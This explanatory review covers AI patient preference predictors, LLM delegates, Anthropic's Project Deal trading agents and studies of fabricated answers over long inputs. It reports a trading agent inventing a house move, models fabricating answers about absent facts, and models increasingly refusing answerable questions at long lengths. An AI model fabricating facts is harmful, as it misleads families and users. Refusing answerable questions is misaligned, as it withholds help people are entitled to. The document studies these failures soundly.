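When patients lose the capacity to make medical decisions, a surrogate, often a close relative, usually decides for them. Under the standard of substituted judgement, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that the answer should settle the matter. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

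*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out that most people never write an advance directive, and that existing directives often fail to cover the situation that arises. Surrogates who decide for incapacitated patients are also fallible. In a 2006 systematic review by Shalowitz and colleagues, the usual benchmark, they predicted patients' choices correctly about 68% of the time.

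In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes how researchers would survey many people about their characteristics, values and choices in hypothetical medical situations, then use the statistical patterns to estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a group. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that treatment should follow the patient's own values rather than correlations with age, race or social class.

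Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Its developers would fine-tune a language model on material by or about the patient, possibly including social media posts. The P4 would then predict which treatment the patient would choose in a given medical situation. It would be a digital twin acting as a delegate, or at least as an adviser to one.

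No finished P4 existed as of April 2026, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites a prototype by Starke and colleagues that used somewhat different machine-learning methods. Its best average accuracy was 70.6%, which its developers considered at least as good as that of typical surrogates. Starke had earlier been one of the critics who doubted that a P4 could soon overcome its technical problems.

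A lead of less than three points over the 68% benchmark is slight, particularly since the two figures come from different people and different questions. Neither figure means much without the kind of baseline used for digital twins. If 70 of 100 people would refuse a treatment, predicting refusal for everyone is 70% accurate but uses no information about any patient. Accuracy also gives the same weight to keeping someone alive who would have refused treatment and letting someone die who would have accepted it, so two predictors with the same accuracy can differ in which of these errors they mostly make.

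Earp and colleagues support the idea that a P4 could do better by citing the two-hour interview study and its accuracy of about 85%. That figure is normalised, so it overstates how often the twins gave the person's actual answer. The interviews helped most where they were relevant to the question, so a P4 would probably need material about illness, dependence and death, which many people hardly mention in their messages.

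Testing a P4 on the patients who need it is nearly impossible because they cannot confirm its predictions. Some will die after treatment stops, and those who recover may have changed their minds because of the illness. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend giving competent people detailed hypothetical cases and comparing their choices with the predictions of relatives and of the P4. Where possible, researchers should also study people who are close to losing capacity. This would allow a fair comparison between relatives and the P4, although people may choose differently in a real illness than in an imagined one.

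### Negotiating and trading for named people

Jarrett and colleagues tested language models as delegates for one step of group decision-making, critiquing a draft consensus statement. Their data came from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed divisive political questions in small groups. They fine-tuned two models, with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters, on the critiques of 1,828 participants and tested them on the other 462. For each critique, a model received the question, the draft and the opinion the participant had already written, so it did not have to infer the person's position from a profile.

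In one example, a participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. Before fine-tuning, the larger model's output cast doubt on whether the tax should exist at all. The smaller fine-tuned model's output endorsed the draft and omitted the warning. Only the larger fine-tuned model's output included both the support and the warning.

Jarrett and colleagues' formal measure of a delegate compares the value of the outcomes with and without it:

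representativity = max L( E[Q(ω) | real people], E[Q(ω) | delegates] )

Here ω is the final outcome, Q its value to the participants, E the average over possible outcomes and L the size of the difference. Despite the name, lower values are better, and zero means using delegates makes no difference. The maximum is over all the decision procedures and value functions under consideration, so a delegate must do well even in the worst case.

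The experiment covered only one procedure and one value function, a model that estimated how much each participant would agree with the statement. By that estimate, fine-tuned delegates caused little or no loss, whether they replaced one participant or the whole group, while delegates that had not been fine-tuned made outcomes clearly worse. But no participants judged the new statements. In a second test, another model compared the results with the originals, and replacing a single critique made little difference whichever delegate wrote it. Jarrett and colleagues suspect this is because the mediating model tends to ignore unusual critiques. If so, a delegate could drop a dissenter's main objection without affecting the measured outcome.

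Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents trade real goods on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, their prices and their preferred style of bargaining. Each employee received a budget of $100. Agents built from the interviews then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without asking the employees for approval. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

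Anthropic ran three more versions of the market for research purposes. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. The table combines the estimates, and the two price estimates use all four markets.

| | Opus compared with Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling | $2.68 higher |
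| Price when buying | $2.45 lower |
| Rated fairness of deals (4 = fair to both sides) | 4.05 compared with 4.06 |

These differences are substantial given the median price of $12. The same broken bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Yet people did not notice the disadvantage. Of the 28 who were represented by each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for sellers' higher asking prices.

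The agents also acted with little information about their owners. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another made up a recent house move while arranging an outing with a colleague's dog. Ordinary customers might do worse, because the participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude and nobody in the market was trying to exploit the agents. Even so, 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service.

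### Consent and responsibility

The traders in Project Deal had volunteered, stated their wishes and knew that their agents' deals would lead to real exchanges. An unconscious patient has usually done none of this, and may never have imagined that software would use their old messages to predict their choice about life support. A defender of the P4 can answer that many patients did not choose the relative who decides for them either. A better answer is to ask people earlier, and Earp and colleagues report a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 should draft an advance directive while the person can still correct or reject it. The directive would then have the person's approval, so the quality of the prediction would matter much less. This approach would not help people who fall ill before anyone has asked them.

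Consent can also go out of date. A person who once wrote that life in a wheelchair would be unbearable may feel differently after a year in one. Relatives' memories and written directives can become outdated too, so this is not a reason to reject only models. For people who can still speak, the obvious remedy is to let them approve each important decision, which would have prevented the purchase of the second snowboard. Earp and colleagues also think doctors should ask incapacitated patients about their present attitudes, as far as they can express them. But if a contented patient with dementia accepts a treatment that their earlier self would have refused, no predictor can resolve the conflict, and someone has to decide which wish counts.

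People can challenge a decision only if they know that something went wrong. Anthropic showed the employees the results of all four markets, but not which model had represented them in each, and those who had got worse prices did not seem to notice. Outside an experiment, a customer would see only one result. A litigant who first learns of a judge's chatbot query from the published opinion has also lost the chance to argue against it. Models are easier to challenge than people in that an opponent can rerun a prompt with different wording, which is impossible with a judge's intuition or a daughter's memory of her father. Newsom made this partly possible by publishing his prompts, but commercial chatbots change and do not let users fix every setting. Waldon and colleagues therefore recommend using open models, recording all the settings, and trying several models and prompts. The parties would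 also need to receive these records before the ruling.

Responsibility is harder to assign. Jarrett and colleagues intend their delegates for simulation, not as substitutes for human accountability, and Newsom and Earp and colleagues likewise leave the decision to a human. But a tired doctor or a frightened son might simply accept the prediction, and then nobody would really have made the decision. Earp and colleagues think a prediction based on a relative's own words might also comfort surrogates, who suffer from believing that the relative's life depends on their guess alone. The same family could be comforted by the prediction and accept it too readily. A hospital could reduce the risk by asking surrogates for their own view before showing them the prediction, and by requiring a named person to give reasons for the final choice. Consumers have less protection. Anthropic says that legal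 frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf do not yet exist, so it is unclear whom the seller of the bike could hold responsible for the missing $27.

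## Why long inputs lead to fabricated answers

Many models invent answers more often as the input grows. People are also less likely to catch the invented answers, because few will read a 500-page case file to confirm that it never mentions something. Models can fabricate from short inputs too. One agent in Project Deal made up a house move after an interview of less than ten minutes, which is short enough for anyone to check.

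### Three errors that look alike

Suppose a model reads a long care file about an elderly man. The file records a penicillin allergy and weekly visits to a day centre but never mentions a dentist.

| Error | Question | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a fact that is there | Does he have any allergies? | None recorded |
| Accepting a false premise | Why did he stop going to the day centre? | He found the journey tiring |
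| Inventing an answer about something absent | Who is his dentist? | Dr Hale |

All three answers sound equally sure, but they need different corrections. A model that replied "not recorded" to every question would never invent a dentist, but it would also miss the allergy. A test therefore needs questions about facts missing from the file to detect invention, and questions about facts in the file so that a model can't score well by always replying "not recorded".

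Models that do well on one kind of question often do badly on another. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) presents questions about patients' long hospital histories, including some that are unanswerable. MedGemma-27B had the highest overall accuracy of the specialised medical models, but others were better at extracting answers that drew on several hospital stays. Models also varied widely in their ability to abstain.

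### From a long text to a wrong answer

The oldest explanation is the position of a fact in the text. In 2023 Liu and colleagues reported that models used facts near the beginning or end of a text more reliably than facts in between, an effect now known as "lost in the middle". Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested whether later models still have this weakness. They shortened Honoré de Balzac's novels to various lengths, inserted invented facts about the characters at ten different depths and gave each model a quiz of 30 questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 found nearly every fact at every depth, but Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on questions that required an inference fell to nearly 50% when the facts were in the middle of the text. The effect therefore now depends on the model.

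A fact's position in a long input can explain why a model misses the penicillin allergy, but position alone cannot explain why the model invents a dentist who appears nowhere in the input.

Competition from irrelevant text comes closer to an explanation. To choose the next token, a model gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. In a single attention unit, the weight of token i is

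aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(sⱼ)

where s is a score for how relevant the token seems and the sum runs over all the tokens. If one token scores 5 and all the others score 0, it receives 13% of the weight among 1,000 others but only 0.15% among 100,000. Real models combine many such units and can learn much sharper scores, so the example exaggerates the problem. But text that resembles the answer does more harm than random text, because it scores highly too. If the care file mentions a podiatrist called Dr Hale, a question about the dentist may draw attention to that name.

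Long inputs also reduce accuracy when nothing in them competes for the model's attention. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts needed for a problem at the start of the input, filler in the middle and the question at the end. They separately checked whether the model could copy the problem word for word. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy at solving them was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

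Du and colleagues then replaced the filler essays with blank spaces. Accuracy generally fell less, which is evidence that competition from the filler matters, but some loss remained. When they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47% at 30,000 tokens. The only remaining difference was the distance between the facts and the question, and they suspect that training leaves models with a bias about position. The commercial models they tested mostly lost less accuracy, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 added the numbers perfectly at every length.

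These experiments counted wrong solutions rather than invented facts. In one example, 25,000 blank spaces led a model to answer that a simple sum had no solution, an unwarranted refusal that is almost the opposite of a fabrication. Length seems to make a model use the text less well, and other factors determine whether it then invents an answer or refuses.

Training is one reason models fabricate answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students who guess in an exam. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, while abstaining scores none, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this grading.

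Their remedy is to announce a confidence threshold t and charge t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. The expected score for answering becomes

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.9, a mistake costs nine points, so a guess is worthwhile only for a model that is more than 90% likely to be right. The argument concerns language models in general. It explains why they guess, but not why they would guess more often about longer documents.

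Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined how ten fairly small models internally choose between answering and abstaining. Before producing the first token of a reply, a model scores every token it could use. They took the highest score among ordinary tokens and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, this margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time, so the models' internal states contained information about which questions had no answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions. Components in the earlier layers raised the margin and later components lowered it, but often not by enough to change the outcome.

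These findings suggest how a model reading a long file could invent a dentist. No passage says that the dentist is missing, so the model must rule out the whole text to justify answering "not stated", while one near match is enough to suggest a name. A longer file contains more near matches, and the model uses each passage less well. Training that rewards guessing then makes the model more likely to give the name than to express doubt. This account is plausible, but none of these experiments tests the whole chain from length to invention.

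### Measuring invention at three lengths

To count fabricated answers, a researcher has to be certain that the answer is absent from the documents, which is difficult when the documents are real. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, solved this with RIKER, a method that generates the documents from a known set of facts. A program fills a database with fictional people, companies and contracts, and fixed templates turn the entries into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. If a question names a tenant who is not in the database, any specific answer must be fabricated. Other questions are about a detail that a particular document leaves out, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets.

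In this first study, the model GLM-4.6 invented answers to 10.2% of such questions at 32,000 tokens, 22.9% at 128,000 and 78.6% at 200,000. Only the sharp rise at 200,000 tokens is secure. The 32,000-token test had 110 questions, of which about 11 concerned absent facts, and each model answered them eight times. At 128,000 tokens, Roig also ran a larger check with four sets of 150 such questions, and GLM-4.6 invented answers to only 9.7% of them. Qwen3-Next-80B appeared to improve from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, which Roig attributes mainly to the small number of questions in the 32,000-token test.

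A much larger study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), followed in March 2026. It used the same method with more questions, four temperatures and three kinds of hardware, and the models processed 172 billion tokens in total. All 35 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters, so the study did not cover closed commercial models such as Claude or Gemini. The models ranged from tiny to some of the largest available, and included Meta's Llama, IBM's Granite and the Chinese families Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and MiniMax. Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI systems to businesses, and nobody had replicated the results with a different method.

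At 32,000 tokens, only 7 of the 35 models invented answers to fewer than 10% of the questions about absent facts, and the median model did so for about 25%. At 128,000 tokens, 5 of 26 models stayed below 10%. At 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 models did, and the lowest rate was 10.25%. The table gives the rates for eight of the models.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
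| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |

These figures are best cases, because Roig reports each one at the temperature and hardware that produced the fewest fabricated answers. A company would need to run its own tests to know which settings to choose.

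The result at 200,000 tokens is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. Only two of the seven models that stayed below 10% at the shortest length were tested at 200,000 tokens, because the others did not support inputs that long. Those two were GLM 4.6, whose performance fell sharply in both of Roig's studies, and Qwen3 Next, which was only slightly above 10%. GLM 4.5 was not tested at this length, so we don't know how it would have done.

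Length also harms some models more than others. The fabrication rates of MiniMax M2 and DeepSeek V3.1 barely changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and Qwen3 4B invented answers about a quarter of the time at all three lengths. Llama 3.1 8B invented fewer answers at 128,000 tokens, though it also became worse at finding facts that were in the text. At 32,000 tokens, rates ranged from 1.19% to 78.27% across models, a wider range than length produced in any single model, so choosing a different model could make more difference than shortening the text.

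Roig's longer inputs also contained more documents. In the first study, the number rose from 110 in the shortest tests to 637 in the longest. The increase in fabricated answers could therefore come from length itself, from the larger number of similar leases and reports, or from both. The distinction may not matter much to someone choosing a model to read case files, because longer files usually contain more similar entries too.

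How accurately a model extracted facts from a document was a poor guide to how often it invented answers when the facts were absent. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B had similar extraction accuracy, at 91.47% and 90.18%. But GLM 4.5 Air invented answers to 3.37% of the questions about absent facts, compared with 49.50% for Llama.

Builders of stand-ins often set the temperature to zero, but this does not reliably prevent fabrication. A higher temperature led to fewer fabricated answers in 48 of 90 combinations of model, input length and hardware. A temperature of zero also made some models more likely to repeat themselves endlessly on long inputs. At 200,000 tokens, GLM 4.7 did so in 2.59% of its replies at a temperature of zero, compared with 0.05% at a temperature of 1.

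### Newer models and the cost of refusing

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) reports a very different result from a July 2026 experiment. Eliav tested the commercial models Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with two open-weight Qwen models, on an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures. A program generated the encyclopedia without a language model, and no company could have included it in its training data. Eliav cut it to six lengths, from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens, and presented the same facts as Markdown lists, plain lines, prose or tables. Only Sonnet 5 and Gemini could take the two longest versions.

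Up to 64,000 tokens, every model recalled at least 98% of the facts in every format. From 128,000 tokens, recall depended on the format. Haiku recalled 38.3% of the facts from plain lines, compared with 82% to 87% from the other three formats. But at the longest length, Sonnet 5 did best with plain lines, recalling 86.7% of the facts, compared with 66.7% from both Markdown and prose. No format was best for every model and length, so a builder has to test the combination they intend to use.

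The models invented nothing in 5,760 answers to questions about absent facts. They also rarely accepted false premises. One question, for example, asked whether it was right that a certain star was 500,000 kilometres wide, when the text gave 412,000. The highest rate of agreement with false premises in any combination of model, format and length was 8.3%, or 5 answers out of 60.

Instead, the models refused more often. The table shows how often they declined to answer the questions with false premises, even though the text contained the information needed to correct those premises.

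| Model | 2,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 70.4% | 89.6% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.4% | 31.7% | 21.7% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.4% | 0.4% | 4.2% | 25.0% |
| Qwen 27B | 0.8% | 12.5% | 36.2% | not tested |
| Qwen 35B | 3.8% | 8.8% | 15.4% | not tested |

The increase also appeared on a fixed set of 20 questions that Eliav repeated at every length, so harder questions cannot explain it. The increase makes it harder to interpret a model's lack of invented answers. Declining was the only correct response to a question about an absent fact, so a model that declined everything would have earned a perfect score. Haiku invented no answers at 128,000 tokens, but this is weak evidence that it could tell absent facts from present ones. The evidence is much stronger for Gemini, which, up to 64,000 tokens,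 almost never refused a question with a false premise, recalled nearly every fact and still invented nothing.

Newer training may partly explain why Eliav found no fabricated answers and Roig found so many. Roig also used business documents, which resemble one another in more complicated ways than encyclopedia entries do. Commercial development alone cannot explain the difference, because the two Qwen models were open-weight and did not fabricate anything either.

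Claude Haiku 4.5's results show how much the test matters. In the experiment with Balzac's novels, which also included this model, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili scored it at 83.2% for avoiding fabrication, where 100% would mean none. A stricter prompt, which told the model to say so if the answer was not in the text, left the score almost unchanged at 82.4%, even though the standard prompt seemed likely to encourage fabrication by asking for the most logical answer or a reasonable inference. A fabrication rate therefore describes a model on a particular task and needs checking before anyone applies it to another.

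Input length had little effect on fabrication in that experiment. At its maximum of a million tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 86.0% for avoiding fabrication, compared with an average of 86.5% across all lengths. Of the four models, Haiku dropped the most under the standard prompt, by about five points.

The stricter prompt made some models miss more of the facts stated in the input. With GPT-5 mini at its full 272,000 tokens, the score for avoiding fabrication rose from 73% to 90%, but the share of stated facts it found fell from 89% to 72%. Averaged across all lengths, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 4.5 points on avoiding fabrication and lost less than one on finding facts. Telling a model not to make things up is therefore worth trying, provided the builder also checks how many stated facts the model then misses.

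Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are the newest models in these experiments, but not the strongest available at the end of 2026. Their results are a better guide to current systems than those of the 2025 models, though still an imperfect one.

### Reading a case file or an interview

Even when a model rarely invents answers, the chance of at least one invention grows with the number of questions. Suppose a social worker asks a model ten questions about facts that a case file does not contain, and the model invents an answer to 10% of such questions. If the errors are independent, the chance that it invents none of the ten answers is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one invention is about 65%. That chance would be 11% at the 1.19% rate that GLM 4.5 achieved in its best setting, and 94% at the median model's rate of 25%.

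Errors may not be independent, because one confusing file could cause several. In the extreme case, the model would invent all ten answers for one file in ten and none for the rest. The chance of a given file containing any invention would then be only 10%, but the answers for the affected files would be useless. The average is one invention per file whether the errors are independent or clustered, and the social worker can't tell from the replies which pattern they follow.

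False premises may be a greater problem in medical histories than the encyclopedia experiment suggests. In *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?*, Akinrele, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models questions about 100 patients, whose histories averaged about 35,000 tokens and 29 hospital stays. In 286 of the 1,000 questions, the premise had no support in the record but resembled something that had happened during a real stay. Models that did well on the answerable questions did not necessarily reject the unsupported ones. A nearly true premise is probably much harder to reject than a wrong width for a fictional star, and people who ask about a real case file will often misremember it in this way.

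Most digital twins work with shorter texts. The answers in the two-hour interviews that Park and colleagues used came to roughly 9,000 tokens. The full records in the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues were about 32,000 tokens, the length of Roig's shortest test. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main reason those twins resembled the people they modeled so poorly. It is a more serious concern when a builder adds years of messages, medical notes or correspondence to a personal record.

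A twin risks two of the three errors even with a short interview, because survey questions often contain premises. "How many hours a week does your husband work?" assumes the person has a husband. If the interview describes a widow, the faithful response is that the question does not apply. But if the prompt allows only the listed options, the model can't give that response. The prompt then encourages guessing, as does an exam that gives no credit for a blank.

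A twin exists to predict answers that the person has not yet given, so refusing whenever the record lacks an answer would not be a solution either. The user does need to be able to tell a prediction from a report. If a patient's file never mentions ventilators, "she would probably refuse one" may be a reasonable inference from her other wishes, but "she told her doctor that she would refuse one" is a fabrication, and a family could end treatment because of it. A twin should therefore present its predictions separately from what the record contains. Some builders use reasoning templates partly for this purpose.

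Before relying on such a system, a hospital or agency can test it with its own questions about files as long as those its staff normally use. Some questions should be about facts in the file, some should rest on a premise that is almost true, and some should be about things not in the file. Staff need to know the right answers in advance, and they should count wrongful refusals as well as fabricated answers.

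## Organising a long personal record before the model answers

A builder with hundreds of a person's answers can give them to the model in several forms. The simplest is the raw record, with every question and answer in its original order. Another is a free summary, for which another language model selects, condenses and arranges the content. A sectioned profile is also condensed, but the builder decides in advance what the sections are and what belongs in each.

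Condensing the record makes each request cheaper and can remove irrelevant material, but it also loses detail. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the example of a German woman who rated how far she agreed that she gets annoyed when others take her attention away. She chose "Does not apply at all", the lowest of six options. The summary recorded only that she does not get annoyed. A twin that receives only the summary has no information about whether she chose the lowest option or the one above it.

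### A profile in three sections

In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) tested a profile divided into background, decision procedure and evaluation. Background covers who the person is, what they know and what they believe. Decision procedure covers how they reason, including the kinds of mistakes they made on cognitive tests. Evaluation covers what they value, such as their attitude to risk, their budget and how much they would pay for things.

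The test used 100 respondents from Twin-2K-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each section from the person's full transcript, excluding the answers to be predicted. Two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, then answered new questions as that person. This produced 120 scored answers per person, 80 from experiments on biases in judgement and 40 about whether to buy a product at a stated price. Only the persona differed between conditions.

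The table shows differences in overall accuracy, in percentage points. An asterisk marks those that chance is unlikely to explain.

| Comparison | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Sectioned profile instead of raw transcript | +1.27* | +1.19* |
| Sectioned profile instead of free summary of equal length | +1.05* | +0.57 |
| Profile with its headers instead of the same text without them | +0.52 | −0.31 |
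| Two deeper levels of inference instead of stated evidence only | +0.06 and +0.83 | +0.11 and +0.27 |
| Adding evaluation to the other two sections | +1.44* | +1.22* |
| Adding decision procedure to the other two sections | +0.59 | −0.17 |

The gain over the raw transcript is real but small, equivalent to about one and a half of the 120 answers.

Brevity alone does not explain the profile's advantage. GPT-4.1-mini also wrote a free-form summary of each person under the same rules, within 10% of the profile's length, but the profile did better with GPT-5.4-nano. On the pricing questions, the profile did better than the summary with both models, by 2.15 and 1.38 points. Deleting the profile's headers made no detectable difference, so the answering model apparently did not need the labels. If the three-part scheme helps, it probably does so by changing what the extracting model puts into the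 profile.

Deeper inference brought no detectable gain either. At the shallowest of three levels, the extracting model could use only what the person had stated. At the middle level, it could also make labelled inferences from demographics or from several scales that agreed. At the deepest, it could infer more broadly and judge how far to trust the person's self-descriptions.

In the last two rows, describing what people value helped more than describing how they reason. Adding the evaluation section raised pricing accuracy by 3.40 and 2.60 points, unsurprisingly, since the section draws on people's earlier answers about spending. Adding the decision procedure section improved the answers about biases in only one comparison, by 0.59 points, even though its deepest level included predictions of how susceptible the person was to particular biases.

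Ye and colleagues state four limits. They used one panel of respondents, one benchmark and two models from the same family. The free summary differed from the profile in both content and arrangement, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Adding the evaluation section also made the profile longer, and they did not test it against a control of equal length. The 40 pricing questions make up a third of the overall score, although pricing is one of 17 tasks.

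The conclusion depends most on how heavily the pricing questions are weighted. When Ye and colleagues gave every task equal weight, only GPT-5.4-mini's advantage over the raw transcript remained significant, at 1.21 points. The overall benefit of the evaluation section disappeared, partly because adding it lowered accuracy by 7.35 and 11.40 points on questions about sunk costs, which test whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that information about spending helps predict purchases, but weak evidence that values matter more than reasoning in general.

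### When the raw record does better

Kinzinger and Hartmann found that giving models the raw record worked better than giving them a condensed one. They built twins of 500 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that began in 1984. Each full record contained 766 answers, and three open-weight models predicted the answers to 183 other questions. With full records, raw answers gave accuracy 0.3 to 9.8 points higher than narrative summaries did, for every model, with or without reasoning. The raw answers took about 14,900 tokens per person, compared with 5,400 for the summaries.

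Across all record lengths, the form of the record hardly affected the correlation across people. Summaries therefore seem to preserve people's relative ranking but blur their exact answers, as the example of the woman's annoyance suggests. This result contradicts any general rule that shorter is better, but it does not contradict the experiment on the three-part scheme, because Kinzinger and Hartmann did not test a sectioned profile.

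The best form may also depend on the model. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) compared personas containing only a political party, a set of common fields or a summary by the errors in estimated differences between groups. The summary worked best for GPT-5.4 and worst for Qwen3.8-27B.

### Seven answers in place of the whole survey

A builder who knows what the twin will have to predict can select evidence for that task. Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), who developed the three-part profile, also tried this approach in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, using the same 40 pricing questions from Twin-2K-500.

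Their program first gave a language model the purchase questions, without anyone's answers, and had it propose traits that might influence the decisions. For each trait, the program collected the relevant survey answers and predicted purchases with and without them. It kept a trait only if including those answers raised average accuracy across 20 people and 20 products. It kept two of the six traits, spending restraint (measured by four survey questions) and a taste for distinctive brands (measured by three). The program then wrote a rule for when each trait should make a purchase more or less likely.

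In one case, the product was a packet of supermarket own-brand chicken wings at $12.98. The person disliked mainstream brands, which counted against buying. Their answers about spending conflicted, so the rule produced no conclusion from them. This twin correctly predicted no purchase, whereas the twin with the full transcript predicted a purchase.

Deng and colleagues tested the finished profile on 30 other people and 20 other products. These people had answered the questions twice, so there were two sets of answers to predict.

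| Basis of the prediction | First answers | Second answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano with the full transcript | 57.3% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano with seven answers and the rule | 62.3% | 62.6% |
| The larger GPT-5.4 with the full transcript | 60.5% | 60.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano with two traits that had failed the test | 57.1% | 55.8% |

The profile in the last row was also short but did no better than the full transcript, so the gain came from choosing the right evidence. The twins still scored far below the 85.0% rate at which people repeated their own answers.

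Some of the gain may come from the rule's general advice, such as weighing price against how necessary the product is, which could improve predictions for anyone. Deng and colleagues also trained a small decision tree to predict people's answers to the purchase questions from the seven survey answers and features of the products. On the test cases, it made the same yes-or-no predictions after they shuffled the survey answers among people, so those answers had not helped it tell the people apart.

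The approach also failed outside pricing. On the questions about biases in judgement, it produced nine candidate traits, but none worked detectably better than giving the model no information about the person.

### Whether a longer record helps

In the German study, longer records helped. Using the full record instead of demographics alone raised accuracy by 5.2 points on average and the correlation across people by 0.22. Most of the improvement came before the last quarter of the questions, which added only 0.006 to the correlation. A twin with no persona already scored 65% to 66%, because many questions had one very common answer. The extra information helped most where people's answers were hardest to guess without it.

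Randomly chosen questions worked about as well as questions with varied answers, which Kinzinger and Hartmann had expected to be the most useful. They conclude that the total amount of information matters. Another reason may be that they split the survey at random into persona questions and test questions, so both covered the same subjects, such as work, housing and migration. A larger random selection is then more likely to include something relevant to each test question.

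Giving models more of a person's social media posts did not steadily reduce their error. Di Cursi and colleagues had models take a personality test as if they had written a person's Facebook posts. In a further test, they supplied the posts in growing portions, using the six longest texts for GPT-4. Some predictions improved, others fluctuated, and some for neuroticism, the tendency towards negative emotions, got worse. The smaller models were more erratic, and one, Gemma, returned invalid output beyond about 3,500 words. These results are a reason not to assume that more text helps, but they don't prove that it doesn't, because six texts are few and all the models are now old.

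Part of the models' difficulty was in using the information once they had it. When the researchers replaced the posts with the person's actual scores on the five traits, only GPT-4 converted them convincingly into questionnaire answers, mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. Even a perfect summary of the posts would therefore be of limited use to a model that can't apply it.

*InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compared longer records with more relevant ones. GPT-4.1 answered interview questions as 100 public figures, using either their earlier answers in chronological order or the 100 earlier answers closest in meaning to the new question. Longer records reduced factual errors up to a point. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged that 16.2% of responses contradicted known facts about the person when GPT-4.1 had 100 earlier answers, compared with 12.7% when it had 500 and 12.4%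 when it had 1,000. The difference between 500 and 1,000 was not significant.

But the 100 relevant answers preserved the person's apparent personality better than 1,000 answers in chronological order, according to all three judging models. Ten relevant answers brought responses closer to what the person had said than 100 random ones did. The models already had some information about these celebrities, so a private person's twin would probably depend even more on the record.

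### What a model does when the record is silent

No survey covers a whole life. The extracting model may fill gaps with invented details when it writes the profile, and the twin may do the same when it answers. Details invented in the profile are harder to notice because the answering model receives them as part of the record. For example, if a record shows only that a retired man's income is tight, but the profile adds that he worries about heating bills, the twin may then invent a winter when he turned off the radiators.

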